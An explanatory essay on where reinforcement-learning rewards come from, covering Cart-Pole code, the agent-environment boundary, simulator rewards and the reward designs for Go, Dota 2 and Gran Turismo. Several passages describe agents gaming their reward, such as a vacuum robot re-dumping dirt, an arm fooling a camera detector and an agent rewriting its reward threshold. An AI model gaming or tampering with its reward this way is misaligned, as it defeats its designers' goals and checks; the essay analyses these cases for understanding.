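# Where a Learning Agent's Reward Comes From: Self-Generated or Supplied by a Simulator

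## What is a reward in machine learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and the team video game Dota 2, and one that outraced champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo.

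The term "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of animal learning, where it means an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to respond the same way in the same situation. Edward Thorndike stated the idea in 1911 as the "Law of Effect", and in the 1960s Marvin Minsky and other researchers began using the word for machines. A reward carries less information than the labelled examples used in supervised learning, the most common other kind of machine learning. A program that learns to recognise cats from labelled photographs is given the right answer every time, while a program that learns from reward gets only a rating of the answer it gave and has to find better ones by trying. For this reason, Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of the reward a "critic" rather than a "teacher".

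### The learning loop

The theory splits every problem into an agent, the learner that chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything that responds to those actions. They interact in steps, and each step follows the same sequence.

The agent first receives an observation, such as a camera image or a few sensor readings. It then picks an action using its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy can be a simple table ("in this situation, turn left") or a large neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The environment changes, partly because of the action, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward. Finally, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly, making the action more probable in that situation if the outcome was good and less probable if it was bad. A training run may repeat this cycle many thousands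 or millions of times.

The reward signal is the number the agent receives at each step. The reward function is the rule that computes it. It takes in the situation, and sometimes also the action and the situation that followed, and returns a single number, which has to capture everything the designer hopes the agent will do. For a robot in a maze, a designer might choose −1 for every step before the exit, so that the shortest route gets the highest total reward. For a walking robot, the reward might be proportional to forward motion, and for a chess program it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

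In reinforcement learning theory, the agent is only the component that learns from reward. Barto warns against picturing it as a whole animal or robot. The rest of the body counts as part of the environment, along with the outside world. Researchers disagree about whether the reward function belongs to the agent or the environment.

### Return and value

An agent that chased only the next reward would play bad chess, since it would see no difference between any two moves that did not end the game. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore aim at the return, which adds up the rewards still to come. Most of them use a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

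G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the next action, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward about 70 steps away still counts half as much as the next one. Discounting can also keep the total finite when a task has no end. A reward of +1 at every step would otherwise add up to infinity, but at γ = 0.99 the total is 100.

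The agent cannot know its return in advance, so many algorithms have it learn a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from each situation if it keeps following its current policy. Reward and value often differ. A chess player who has just won the opponent's queen for nothing receives a reward of 0 because the game is not over, but the position has a high value because it usually leads to a win.

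The value function comes out of the reward function by a simple piece of bookkeeping. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next situation. An accurate value function must obey the same rule, so the algorithm can check its own estimates one step at a time:

error = R + γ × V(next situation) − V(present situation)

A positive error means things went better than estimated, so the algorithm raises the value of the situation the agent just left. It lowers that value when the error is negative. Over many steps, these corrections spread the effect of a distant reward back to the early moves that led to it.

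The designer supplies the reward function, and the agent learns the value function. If a value estimate is wrong, later rewards will differ from what the agent predicted, and the agent will use the error term to correct the estimate. It cannot detect a mistake in the reward function this way because it has no other standard to compare the function with.

Animal learning has a similar division. Primary rewards such as food, water and escape from danger work through processes that evolution built into the nervous system. Secondary rewards, such as the sound of a tin opener for a cat, become rewarding during the animal's life because they have repeatedly come before a primary one. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, match the reward function to primary reward and the value function to secondary reward. They also caution that "reward" in psychology usually means an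 object, such as a food pellet, while in reinforcement learning it is a number that corresponds to a signal the brain produces, perhaps in response to the pellet and perhaps to something else.

### Cart-Pole, and the lines that define "up"

Cart-Pole is a small task that includes all of these parts. A cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to its top, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson described this version in 1983, and it remains a standard exercise for beginners. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation covers the version in Gymnasium, a library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. At each step, which lasts a fiftieth of a simulated second, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Its two actions are to push the cart left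 or right with a fixed force. The agent receives +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. An attempt ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps.

The task needs a definition of a fall, and a person had to write one. In the Python program the lines that matter are these, with remarks added after the # signs:

```
self.theta_threshold_radians = 12 * 2 * math.pi / 360  # twelve degrees
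self.x_threshold = 2.4             # how far the cart may travel

terminated = bool(
    x < -self.x_threshold          # cart too far left
    or x > self.x_threshold        # cart too far right
    or theta < -self.theta_threshold_radians   # pole over to the left
    or theta > self.theta_threshold_radians    # pole over to the right
)
if not terminated:
    reward = 1.0
```

In these lines, x is the position of the cart and theta is the angle of the pole. A pole leaning eleven degrees counts as "up" and gets the same reward as one standing straight, while a pole leaning thirteen degrees counts as fallen, even though a quick push might still have saved it. The physics of carts and poles doesn't determine this twelve-degree limit. The reward also doesn't depend on smoothness, so an agent that jerks the cart violently from side to side for ten seconds gets the full reward. Programmers who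 reuse the task also adopt these choices. For example, appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum* contains the same test and the same reward of 1.0.

With a reward of 1 at each of n steps, the discounted return is (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an attempt that ends in a fall after 50 steps, or one second, has a return of about 39.5, and an attempt that lasts 200 steps has a return of about 86.6. The second attempt is four times as long, but its return is only a little more than twice as large because later steps count for less. The higher return is still enough for the agent to learn to keep the pole up.

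The Farama Foundation offers a second reward function for the same task, which gives −1 on the step of the fall and 0 on every other step.

| Attempt | Plain sum, +1 per step | Return at γ = 0.99, +1 per step | Return at γ = 0.99, −1 for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 50 | 50 | 39.5 | −0.61 |
| Falls at step 200 | 200 | 86.6 | −0.14 |
| Still up at step 500 | 500 | 99.3 | 0 |

Both rules rank the three attempts in the same order, but the second does so only because of the discount. Without it, every fall gives a return of −1, so an agent that drops the pole at once does no worse than one that drops it after nine seconds. An agent can therefore learn quite different things from the two rules, even if the designer intends both to mean "keep it up".

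An older C program for the same task, written by Anderson, uses the −1 rule and the same limits of twelve degrees and 2.4 units of track. It stores reward and estimated value in separate variables. The part of the program that simulates the cart sets the reward, `failure`, to 0 or −1. A small neural network, whose weights start out random, computes the estimated value, `v`. Suppose the network's estimate is −0.30 for the present situation and −0.50 for the one that follows a push. The pole is still up, so the reward is 0. With Anderson's discount rate of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.50) + 0.30 = −0.15. The program lowers its estimate for the earlier situation and makes that push less likely there, even though the reward was 0.

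Learning is slow at first. In the sample run at the end of Anderson's file, the first thousand attempts lasted 13 steps on average and the fourth thousand 28. After 4,638 failures, the program kept the pole up for 180,000 steps, an hour of simulated time, and the run ended there. The program learned this from a reward that was −1 when it crossed a limit someone had chosen and 0 otherwise.

Mathewson (2024) concludes in *The Reward Problem* that Cart-Pole's reward came from its programmers, who decided what was good and bad and then put that decision into a form a computer could evaluate. He finds the same step, though harder to see, in much larger projects. The reward for the program that mastered Go is simple to state, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every other step. But different rule sets for Go can give different winners in rare cases, so the developers had to choose one that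 gives every finished game a computable score.

### When the number and the goal come apart

A reward function can be perfectly clear and still reward the wrong behaviour. In a well-known textbook example, a designer gives a vacuum-cleaning robot one point for each piece of dirt it picks up. If the floor has ten pieces of dirt, the robot gets 10 points for cleaning it. But it can then empty its bag onto the carpet and pick up the same ten pieces for another 10 points, and repeat this until its battery runs out. This policy has a much higher return than cleaning the floor once, so a good learning algorithm will favour it if the robot ever discovers it. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. The algorithm is working correctly when this happens, and a stronger algorithm would find such a policy sooner.

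Milder cases occur in ordinary engineering. Mathewson recounts one from Sony AI's work on Gran Turismo, where the designers at first rewarded their agent for progress along the track. Against a fast opponent, the agent learned to stay behind the other car and collect its progress reward without risking a collision by trying to pass. The designers wanted it to win, so they added a reward for overtaking. They could fix the problem because they were watching the agent and already knew what good racing looked like.

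The obvious fix for the vacuum cleaner is also to change the reward. The designer can reward the robot for how clean the floor is at each moment instead of for the dirt it collects, so that dumping the bag lowers its reward. This is easy in a simulated house, because the simulator keeps a record of every patch of dirt and the reward function can look it up, even for dirt under the sofa that the robot's sensors can't detect. A real house has no such record, so something has to inspect the carpet and judge whether it is clean, and that judgement can be wrong.

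As Barto points out, the standard theory of reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given and leaves aside the processes that generate it. He reasonably counts this as an advantage, because the same algorithms can run a chemical plant or play a board game with almost no assumptions about where the reward comes from. But anyone who applies the theory has to supply the numerical reward.

Inside a program, computing the reward takes a few lines of code. Mathewson replies that "we do not program the world". When a real pole falls over, no line of code sends a −1. The difference is small for a real cart and pole, because an engineer can fit an angle sensor to the hinge and keep the twelve-degree rule. But no sensor directly measures whether a robot has tidied a bedroom or comforted a patient. Such a robot needs a valuation subsystem, which turns what the robot senses about the world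 and itself into reward, and someone or something has to decide what that subsystem will count as good.

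## Who decides what counts as reward or punishment?

Self-generated reward is reward that an agent computes from its own observations or internal state. The agent doesn't necessarily decide what counts as good, because someone else may have written the rule for computing the reward and may be the only one who can change it once the agent is running. For example, an engineer might give a vacuum-cleaning robot a dirt sensor and program its chip with a rule that awards a point for every clean square metre. The robot computes its own reward, but only the engineer can change the rule.

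Animals also compute their own reward, but evolution, not an engineer, produced the rule they use. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that an animal's reward signals always arise within the animal, for example in its dopamine system, a set of nerve cells that release the chemical dopamine. Food is rewarding from birth because ancestors that sought it left more offspring. An animal has little control over what it finds rewarding, so a hungry dog cannot decide to enjoy hunger. Learning changes the animal's value estimates but not its primary reward.

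There are ways around the rule, though. Singh, Lewis and colleagues mention in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that animals with no unmet need will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain. The stimulation raises the reward signal without any of the events that evolution tied it to. In a machine, this would count as reward tampering.

In the method Mathewson describes for training language models, people rank a model's answers from best to worst, and developers train a second network on those rankings. That network then computes a reward for answers nobody has ranked.

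| System | Where the computation happens | Who or what produced the rule | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Cart-Pole | The simulator | A programmer | A programmer |
| Real cart with an angle sensor and an onboard rule | The cart's own computer | An engineer | An engineer |
| Language model trained on rankings | A separate network | The people who ranked answers | The developers |
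| Animal | Its nervous system | Evolution | Almost nobody, within its lifetime |

Much of the argument over where reward "really" comes from is between people who have different columns of this table in mind.

### Outside the learner, inside the animal

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, even if it sits inside the same machine as the agent. They always place the reward computation in the environment because it defines the task facing the agent and so must be "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* quotes this phrase to dispute it.

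Cart-Pole shows what goes wrong when an agent can change how its reward is computed. Suppose the agent had a third action that rewrote the twelve-degree limit on the pole's tilt. It could set the limit to 180 degrees, let the pole hang straight down, and collect +1 at every step. If it could write the reward directly, the best action in every situation would be to write a large number, and it would have no reason to learn to balance the pole. Knowing the reward function doesn't create this problem, because an agent with a complete copy of the function's source code would still have to balance the pole to earn reward.

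The rule applies wherever the computation physically happens. A chip inside a robot can compute the reward and still belong to the environment, as long as the learning component cannot alter what the chip does.

Singh and his co-authors work this out for animals. The usual diagram has two boxes, agent and environment, and puts the critic, the source of the reward, in the environment. They call this picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals, and they credit Sutton and Barto with having said so already. Their own diagram divides the environment in two:

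```
EXTERNAL ENVIRONMENT   (the world outside the body)
      |  sensations             ^  actions
      v                         |
INTERNAL ENVIRONMENT   (the rest of the body, and the critic)
      |  states and rewards     ^  decisions
      v                         |
AGENT                  (the part that learns)
```

The lower two boxes together make up the organism. When a monkey reaches for a fruit, the agent decides to reach, and the internal environment, which includes the muscles, turns that decision into an action. The fruit's taste and smell come from the external environment, and the critic, which is part of the internal environment, turns them into reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that all rewards are internal.

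Barto is an author of both positions, which are consistent because the reward comes from outside the learner but inside the animal. In the longer article, Singh and colleagues say that redrawing the boundary does not materially change the theory and only makes misunderstanding less likely.

An internal reward can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic reward is reward for learning, novelty or skill itself, as when a monkey works at a mechanical puzzle for hours with no food on offer. Both kinds of reward depend on both the animal's internal and external environments. The reward from food depends on how hungry the animal is, and the appeal of the puzzle depends partly on the puzzle. A researcher who knows only that the body computed a reward therefore can't tell whether it was for eating or for finding something out.

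The conclusion that all rewards are internal holds for animals, because nothing outside an animal's nervous system ordinarily sends reward signals into it. A machine can be designed this way but need not be. The simulated Cart-Pole agent, for example, has no body, and its critic is a few lines in the program that also simulates the track.

### A world that only changes state

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objects to treating reward as something the environment gives out. He argues that the world only changes state, and the agent has to interpret the change as good or bad. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* agrees with him and compares reward to perception. Animals have no direct access to the world, so their brains infer what is out there from electrical impulses. Photons exist, for example, but the brain constructs colour. The post argues that the agent must likewise infer reward by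 observing how the world changes, and that the reward mechanism therefore belongs in the model of the agent.

Sutton and Barto would agree that a falling pole does not emit a −1. Part of the disagreement is over the word "environment", which they use for everything the learner cannot change and Goldberg uses for the world itself. Goldberg's usage is more helpful in practice because it tells the builder of an agent that reward has to be supplied, whereas a builder who considers reward part of the environment can expect it to arrive with the observations.

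In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make a similar but broader complaint. They argue that researchers put most of their effort into modelling environments and too little into modelling agents, a habit they call the "environment spotlight".

A valuation subsystem has to infer facts and then score them, and the comparison with colour covers only the inference. A household robot may infer from its camera that there is milk on the floor, and it can be right or wrong about that, but nothing in the image makes the milk bad. A cleaning robot should give it a low score, while a robot dressing a film set for a food fight should perhaps give it a high one. The agent therefore also needs a rule for scoring how good or bad the facts are. Goldberg makes a good case for where that rule has to run once there is no simulator, but doesn't address who should write it.

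### Fair comparison, and the people behind the number

Mathewson considers the same choice from the perspective of testing agents. If the environment supplies the reward, a researcher can compare several agents against a single definition of success. He argues that this is impossible if each agent computes its own reward. A vacuum cleaner that gives itself ten points per crumb can report a higher total than one that gives itself a single point, even if it cleans worse. On the other hand, when agents compute their own rewards, people who design environments don't have to design rewards as well, and the signal may be easier for the agent to interpret.

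His worry is legitimate, but fair comparison needs an outside measure, which doesn't have to be the reward the agents learn from. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* distinguishes the objective reward function, which represents what the designer wants and is a fixed part of the problem, from the agent's reward function, which the designer chooses for training. In their 2009 paper, Singh and his co-authors similarly used a fitness function as the outside measure to compare thousands of candidate reward functions.

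Mathewson's own example from Dota 2 also suggests this. OpenAI wanted its agents to win matches, but it trained them on a weighted mixture of signals from the game, with weights chosen by Dota experts. The team also trained an agent that was rewarded only for winning and penalized only for losing. That agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training. The two reward functions use different units, so comparing their totals would be meaningless, but the agents can still be compared by the number of matches they win.

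Mathewson argues that the reward has come from human judgement not just in Cart-Pole and Go but in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, and he invites readers to correct him. He expects this to continue. Writing code is the bluntest way to convey that judgement. People can also demonstrate a task, and inverse reinforcement learning then searches for a reward function that would explain what they did. They can also press a button when a robot does well, or rank recordings of its attempts.

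Mathewson then asks which humans decide what counts as reward. Game designers and researchers supplied most of the early rewards. Driving experts helped with those for Gran Turismo, and some later projects learned a reward function from the preferences of many people with no special expertise. Mathewson sees an ethical question whenever the people who design the reward are not the people who live with the resulting behaviour. For example, a manufacturer might reward a delivery robot for speed, without giving any say to the pedestrians who have to step off the pavement.

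His claim describes the record up to 2024 and doesn't prove that the pattern must continue. He accepts that agents might one day reward each other or design each other's reward functions. He also mentions projects in which a language model does the ranking instead of people. Developers still choose that model, so human judgement enters one step earlier.

### Is the boundary only notation?

A sceptic could say that none of this matters, since the boundary is a line on a diagram. For a fixed task with a fixed environment, the sceptic is nearly right. Let ρ (rho) be a rule that turns an observation o into a reward. With the reward outside, the environment sends o together with ρ(o). With the reward inside, the environment sends o, and the agent computes ρ(o). In both cases, a given run of observations has the return

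G = ρ(o₁) + γρ(o₂) + γ²ρ(o₃) + …

Every possible run therefore has the same return, every policy has the same expected return, and the best policy does not change. The learning algorithm receives the same rewards in the same order and makes the same adjustments.

Where we draw the line between agent and environment can affect an algorithm's theoretical guarantees even when it doesn't affect the algorithm's behavior. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, looks at a different component, the step that prepares observations for the learner. Programs that learn Atari games usually shrink the screen image first, and a researcher can count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. Many algorithms behave identically either way. But the ideal value function they are supposed to learn takes different inputs in the two descriptions, and guarantees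 that depend on it can change.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one available action. The action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can represent just one estimate, 0.5 for both. If the analyst treats A and B as distinct, the estimate is off by 0.5 each time. Its mean squared error is 0.25, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least

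0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

If the environment includes a step that blurs A and B together, the learner faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5. Its estimate is then exact, and the same theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions, since it has no choice to make. Jiang's remedy is an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees do not depend on the boundary. He doesn't study the effect of moving the reward function, so this is only a parallel, but it shows that the choice of boundary can matter to the theory of an algorithm even when it is only notation for the algorithm itself.

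The larger exception comes from engineering. The sceptic's argument assumes that the environment stays the same, and people who train agents in simulation usually plan to replace it. Here are the two arrangements as simplified code:

```
# The environment computes the reward
observation, reward = environment.step(action)
agent.learn(observation, reward)

# The agent computes the reward
observation = environment.step(action)
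reward = agent.evaluate(observation)
agent.learn(observation, reward)
```

Suppose an engineer replaces the simulated cart with a real one. In the first arrangement, the reward function was part of the simulator, and the real cart returns only sensor readings, so someone has to write the function again. In the second arrangement, `evaluate` is part of the agent and will still work if the real sensors report the pole's angle in the same form as the simulated ones did.

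That condition is hard to meet for most tasks, though it is easy for pole balancing. The equation above also depends on it, since ρ takes only the observation. Many simulated rewards depend on facts that the agent's sensors miss, like the dirt under the sofa. To compute such a reward itself, the agent would have to estimate the missing facts. This changes the optimisation problem, because a policy that scores well on the estimate may not be the one that scores best on the original rule.

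Keeping the reward rule inside the agent has its own drawback when the task changes and the agent doesn't. A factory that gives the same robot arm a new job each week would want each job to come with its own reward rule, because otherwise someone would have to remember to remove last week's rule from the arm. A single learning program can practise Cart-Pole and then another task because each environment supplies its own reward. This convenience is probably one reason why supplying reward from the environment became standard.

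The boundary between agent and environment may also move after the designer draws it. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as the agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. If control defines the boundary, as it does for Sutton and Barto, then a robot that learns to use a screwdriver may gain control of things that used to be outside it, perhaps including the housing of its own dirt sensor. Sutton and Barto's rule requires the reward to stay outside the agent's control, and drawing the critic in a separate box doesn't ensure that.

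### Can an agent choose its own reward function?

So far, someone or something other than the agent has always produced the rule that determines what counts as reward or punishment. A fully autonomous agent would produce its own. But to choose a reward function, it would need a standard for telling better ones from worse ones, and that standard would already function as a reward function.

Suppose a Cart-Pole agent could choose its own reward function and rated each option by the return it could get under that function. A function that gives 1,000 at every step, whatever happens, would rate higher than any sensible one. At γ = 0.99, its return is 100,000, while the return under the ordinary function is at most 100. But every policy gets the same return under the new function, so the agent has no reason to prefer balancing the pole to dropping it.

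The agent could instead use its present reward function to rate the candidates, by estimating how long the pole would stay up if it trained itself with each one. This is workable and might lead to real changes. For instance, the agent might add a penalty for jerky movements if smoother pushes kept the pole up longer. But it would be making that choice using the old rule about the pole, which a programmer wrote.

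A third procedure would give the agent a separate, higher standard for judging reward functions, but the same question then arises about that standard. Mathewson writes that natural selection produced biological reward signals in accordance with some fitness function. He asks where that function came from and suggests that it may have come from primary motivators such as getting food. He then asks what an artificial agent's primary motivators would be and where they would come from.

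Using curiosity as the reward, in the form of surprise, removes the need for a list of good and bad outcomes, but someone still has to choose surprise. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* argues that this is the wrong choice for anyone who wants human curiosity, because people have studied the night sky for millennia even though it is among the most predictable things there are. The post also borrows a thought experiment from Rosa Cao, in which a stone produces an endless, perfectly regular stream of blood. An agent rewarded for surprise would lose interest after a day or two, once there was nothing left to predict, while a scientist would become more puzzled every day. The post allows that some other formula might reward the search for explanations. Someone would still have to choose explanation over surprise, because neither formula determines which is better to reward.

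For animals, the regress ends in natural selection. Ancestors differed in what they found rewarding, and some left more descendants. No one chose a standard for this process, and "fitness function" is a researcher's name for the outcome. For machines, the regress has so far ended with a person who wrote the reward function, ranked the answers or set up the search. An agent can still revise its standards a great deal, but it cannot choose its first standard for a reason, because any reason would depend on a standard it already had.

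In this argument, standards form a hierarchy, but it isn't obvious that people's values work that way. Someone may give up ambition for a friendship and later reconsider the friendship out of fairness, with no single value on top. This is consistent with the regress, since a person who revises one value in light of others still starts with some values. But the argument doesn't rule out a theory in which values arise from one another in a circle.

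The enactive approach in cognitive science offers such a theory. De Pinedo traces one strand of it from the philosopher Hans Jonas and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela to the recent work of Ezequiel Di Paolo, which combines theory with computer and robot models to explain how mind is connected with life. On this approach, a living thing has to keep itself going, so some events matter to it before any component scores them. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) therefore reject built-in "value systems", components that label things good or bad for the rest of an agent. Barrett describes the alternative as a circular process of "value-guided value generation", in which an organism's values guide activity that produces further values. He contrasts this with theories of cognition as problem-solving, most of which either leave out values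 or take them as given.

The critique applies well to Cart-Pole. When the pole falls, nothing bad happens to the program. The reward is −1 because a programmer decided that falling is bad, and copying that rule from the simulator into the agent would not make the fall matter to the agent. If "self-generated" means that an agent has values of its own, computing the reward inside the agent is not enough to make it self-generated.

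Evidence that animals have built-in values counts against the critique. Singh and colleagues review findings that contradict psychologists' earlier theory that animals learn to be curious because exploring leads to food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a connection. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one. A learned reward also fades unless the original reward keeps following it, but the appeal of exploring does not fade in this way. Singh and colleagues conclude that most of the evidence favours a drive that evolution built in.

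An enactivist could accept all of this and reply that a disposition present at birth needn't belong to a separate component that assigns scores. The findings concern where curiosity comes from and provide little evidence about how the nervous system is organised, so this part of the dispute remains open. But they make it hard to argue that an organism generates all of its values through its own activity.

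The circle has a more practical drawback for someone building a household robot. A robot doesn't need a tidy bedroom to keep itself running. If its values grew only out of its own needs, it might come to care about its battery and motors, and about the bedroom only when clutter got in its way. The people who sleep there want the room tidy for their own reasons, and the robot can act on those reasons only if its valuation subsystem gets them from outside the robot.

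## What does a simulator supply that the real world does not?

Designers of a robot that tidies a real bedroom must build it a valuation subsystem. In simulation, they can postpone this work because the simulator already stores the facts that the reward depends on.

Take a robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf. In a simulator, the whole reward function can be one line:

```
reward = 1.0 if distance(cup.position, shelf.target) < 0.03 else 0.0
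```

The arm earns 1 if the middle of the cup is within three centimetres of a chosen spot on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. This rule also rewards an arm that is still gripping the cup or has laid it on its side. The designer can rule out both cases by adding checks on the cup's tilt and the width of the gripper's opening, because the simulator stores those values too.

In a simulator, the reward function can read a cup's position from a variable such as `cup.position`. A real kitchen has no such variable, so to get the same reward there, an engineer has to replace five things the simulator supplies: exact state, certain detection of events, a clear end to each attempt, resets, and a scorer that the robot arm cannot reach.

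### What the one line depends on

A physics simulator must track every object's position because it calculates each moment from the one before. The reward function reads the same variables. Exact facts available to the program but not to the agent's sensors are called privileged state. For example, a robot arm learning to place a cup on a shelf may rely on a simulated camera whose view of the cup is blocked half the time. NVIDIA's *Reinforcement Learning for Robots*, an online course, draws this distinction with a dishwashing robot. The state of the kitchen includes where the dishes are and how much washing they still need, but the robot gets only what its sensors pick up. A policy trained with privileged rewards can become very good at placing cups even if the robot has no component that reports whether a cup is on the shelf.

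Simulators also detect events with certainty. The program has to work out when two objects touch to calculate the forces between them, so the reward function can look up a collision without extra computation. A real robot arm has to infer a collision from a jolt in its motors or a sound, and it may miss a light knock or mistake a slammed door for a crash.

A simulator also determines when to judge an attempt. The attempt ends after a fixed number of steps or when a condition in the code is met, such as the pole tilting past twelve degrees in Cart-Pole. A cup at the edge of a real shelf may look fine when a robot arm lets go, then fall a minute later when someone shuts the cupboard. A kitchen robot therefore needs a rule for when a task is over, and perhaps another for taking back a reward.

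A simulator can reset the world after each attempt, which makes training more convenient. In an example from NVIDIA's course, training without a simulator means filling a room with identical robots that someone has to put back perfectly for every trial, even if there are only 100. In simulation, the course's example task for a four-legged robot runs at about 90,000 frames per second on one graphics card. Resets also remove a class of consequences from the reward. A cup that breaks in simulation is whole again at the next attempt, so a designer can leave breakage out of the reward function and lose very little. In a real kitchen the cup stays broken, and the valuation subsystem needs some figure for how bad that is compared with an untidy shelf.

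In the simulator, the arm also can't access the code that scores it, so unless the simulator has a bug, it can raise its reward only by moving the cup. In the real kitchen, the arm can bump the camera that provides the evidence, block its view or hold a cup up in front of it.

### The same cup, judged by a camera

Without coordinates, the kitchen robot needs a success detector, a trained model that judges from sensor data whether the task has been done. Suppose its designers train one on photographs that people have labelled, and it passes 90% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones. Suppose also that the arm is still a beginner and succeeds 2% of the time. These figures are an illustration, not measurements. Out of 1,000 attempts:

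- 20 succeed, and the detector passes 18 of them.
- 980 fail, and the detector passes 49 of them.

The arm receives 67 rewards, and 49 of them, or 73%, are for failures. Yet this detector gives the right verdict on about 95% of the attempts. The trouble is that failures are so common at this stage that a small error rate on them outweighs all the real successes. If s is the success rate, d the share of successes that the detector passes and f the share of failures that it passes, then

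share of rewards that go to failures = f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + ds]

| Success rate of the arm | Share of rewards that go to failures |
|---|---|
| 2% | 73% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.6% |

So the detector is least useful early in training, when the arm most needs guidance. To bring false passes down to 10% of all passes when the arm succeeds in 2% of attempts, the designers would have to cut the share of failures that the detector passes from 5% to about 0.2%.

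If the errors are random, the agent can still learn even though 73% of rewards go to failed attempts. A real success earns 0.9 on average and a failure only 0.05, so over time the agent comes to favor movements that lead to success. Learning is slower because most of the rewards strengthen movements that didn't work.

Errors that follow a pattern are a bigger problem. Suppose the detector passes 95% of attempts in which the arm holds the cup between the camera and the shelf, so that it seems to be standing there. This trick earns 0.95 on average, while putting the cup on the shelf earns 0.90 even if the arm never misses. An arm that finds the trick will keep using it. The designers could easily miss this when testing the detector, because an untrained arm's failures rarely include the trick, and the average error rate would still be 5%. In the simulator the trick earns nothing, because the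 cup's coordinates don't depend on the camera's angle.

### Go, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo

A simulated game comes with a reward that someone has already designed. *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems* (Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues, 2019) observes that these games give the agent an explicit reward along with its sensor data, while for real driving someone still has to design one.

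Go's reward depends only on who won, but human players seldom determine the winner by counting every point. Course notes from the University of Alberta explain that players usually stop once they agree on what the final score would be, which means agreeing on which stones are "dead", or sure to be captured if play went on. A program that plays itself millions of times has no other player with whom to agree on the score.

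Developers got around this problem by using area scoring, which counts the points a player's stones occupy plus the empty points that only their colour reaches. The forum post *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?* (2017) explains that players can then capture every dead stone without affecting the result, which lets the program score the board automatically. Under Japanese rules, players can lose points by filling in their own territory. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, used a form of area scoring and ended each game when both players passed or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.

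A mistake in such rules can end up in the trained program. The developers of KataGo, another Go program, revised their rules around the start of 2021 because they differed from the Japanese rules on a situation called double ko death. The developers warn that networks trained under the old rules may still evaluate it incorrectly, even when the rest of the software is up to date.

Dota 2 also has a clear winner, but a game lasts about 45 minutes and takes the agent about 20,000 steps, so it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which steps mattered. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists 21 things that the reward function counts, each with a weight chosen by hand. Winning adds 5, each unit of gold gained adds 0.006, and the death of a hero, the character an agent controls, subtracts 1. Every second a hero spends in the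 wrong lane of the map subtracts 0.15.

Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6. The team subtracted this amount because a kill also brings gold and experience points, which have their own weights and already made killing very rewarding. Health counts for more when a hero has little left, so losing the last tenth lowers the reward over four times as much as losing the first tenth. Every reward except the one for winning shrinks to 0.6 of its value every ten minutes, because heroes grow so powerful that the last part of the game would otherwise dominate the learning.

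The Dota 2 reward also uses privileged state. Because only one side can win, the program subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own, and that average includes rewards for gaining gold. The agent observes current gold only for its own side and can't see units hidden elsewhere on the map, so it could only estimate its own reward.

It is less clear how much the agent needed this hand-weighting. Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function once, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. In a smaller run, they rewarded the agent only for winning or losing, which was still determined by the game. This agent learned slowly but, to their surprise, came to beat a hand-written opponent consistently. On the rating scale they used, that opponent scores about 100, the win-or-lose agent reached 155, and the version that beat the world champions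 scored 254. The smaller run used far less computing power, so the gap doesn't show that the simple reward would have failed at full scale. The detailed weights clearly made learning faster, but they may have had no other effect.

The reward function for Gran Turismo took more revision. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, call it a "hand-tuned linear combination". Its eight components are weighted differently for each of three tracks. The main one measures how far the car has moved along the centre line, so the agent could gain reward by cutting corners. To discourage this, the team withheld the reward whenever the car was off the course and added a penalty that grew with the square of its speed. On the fastest track the squared penalty could have become enormous, so they made it proportional to speed there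 and doubled it at two difficult sets of bends.

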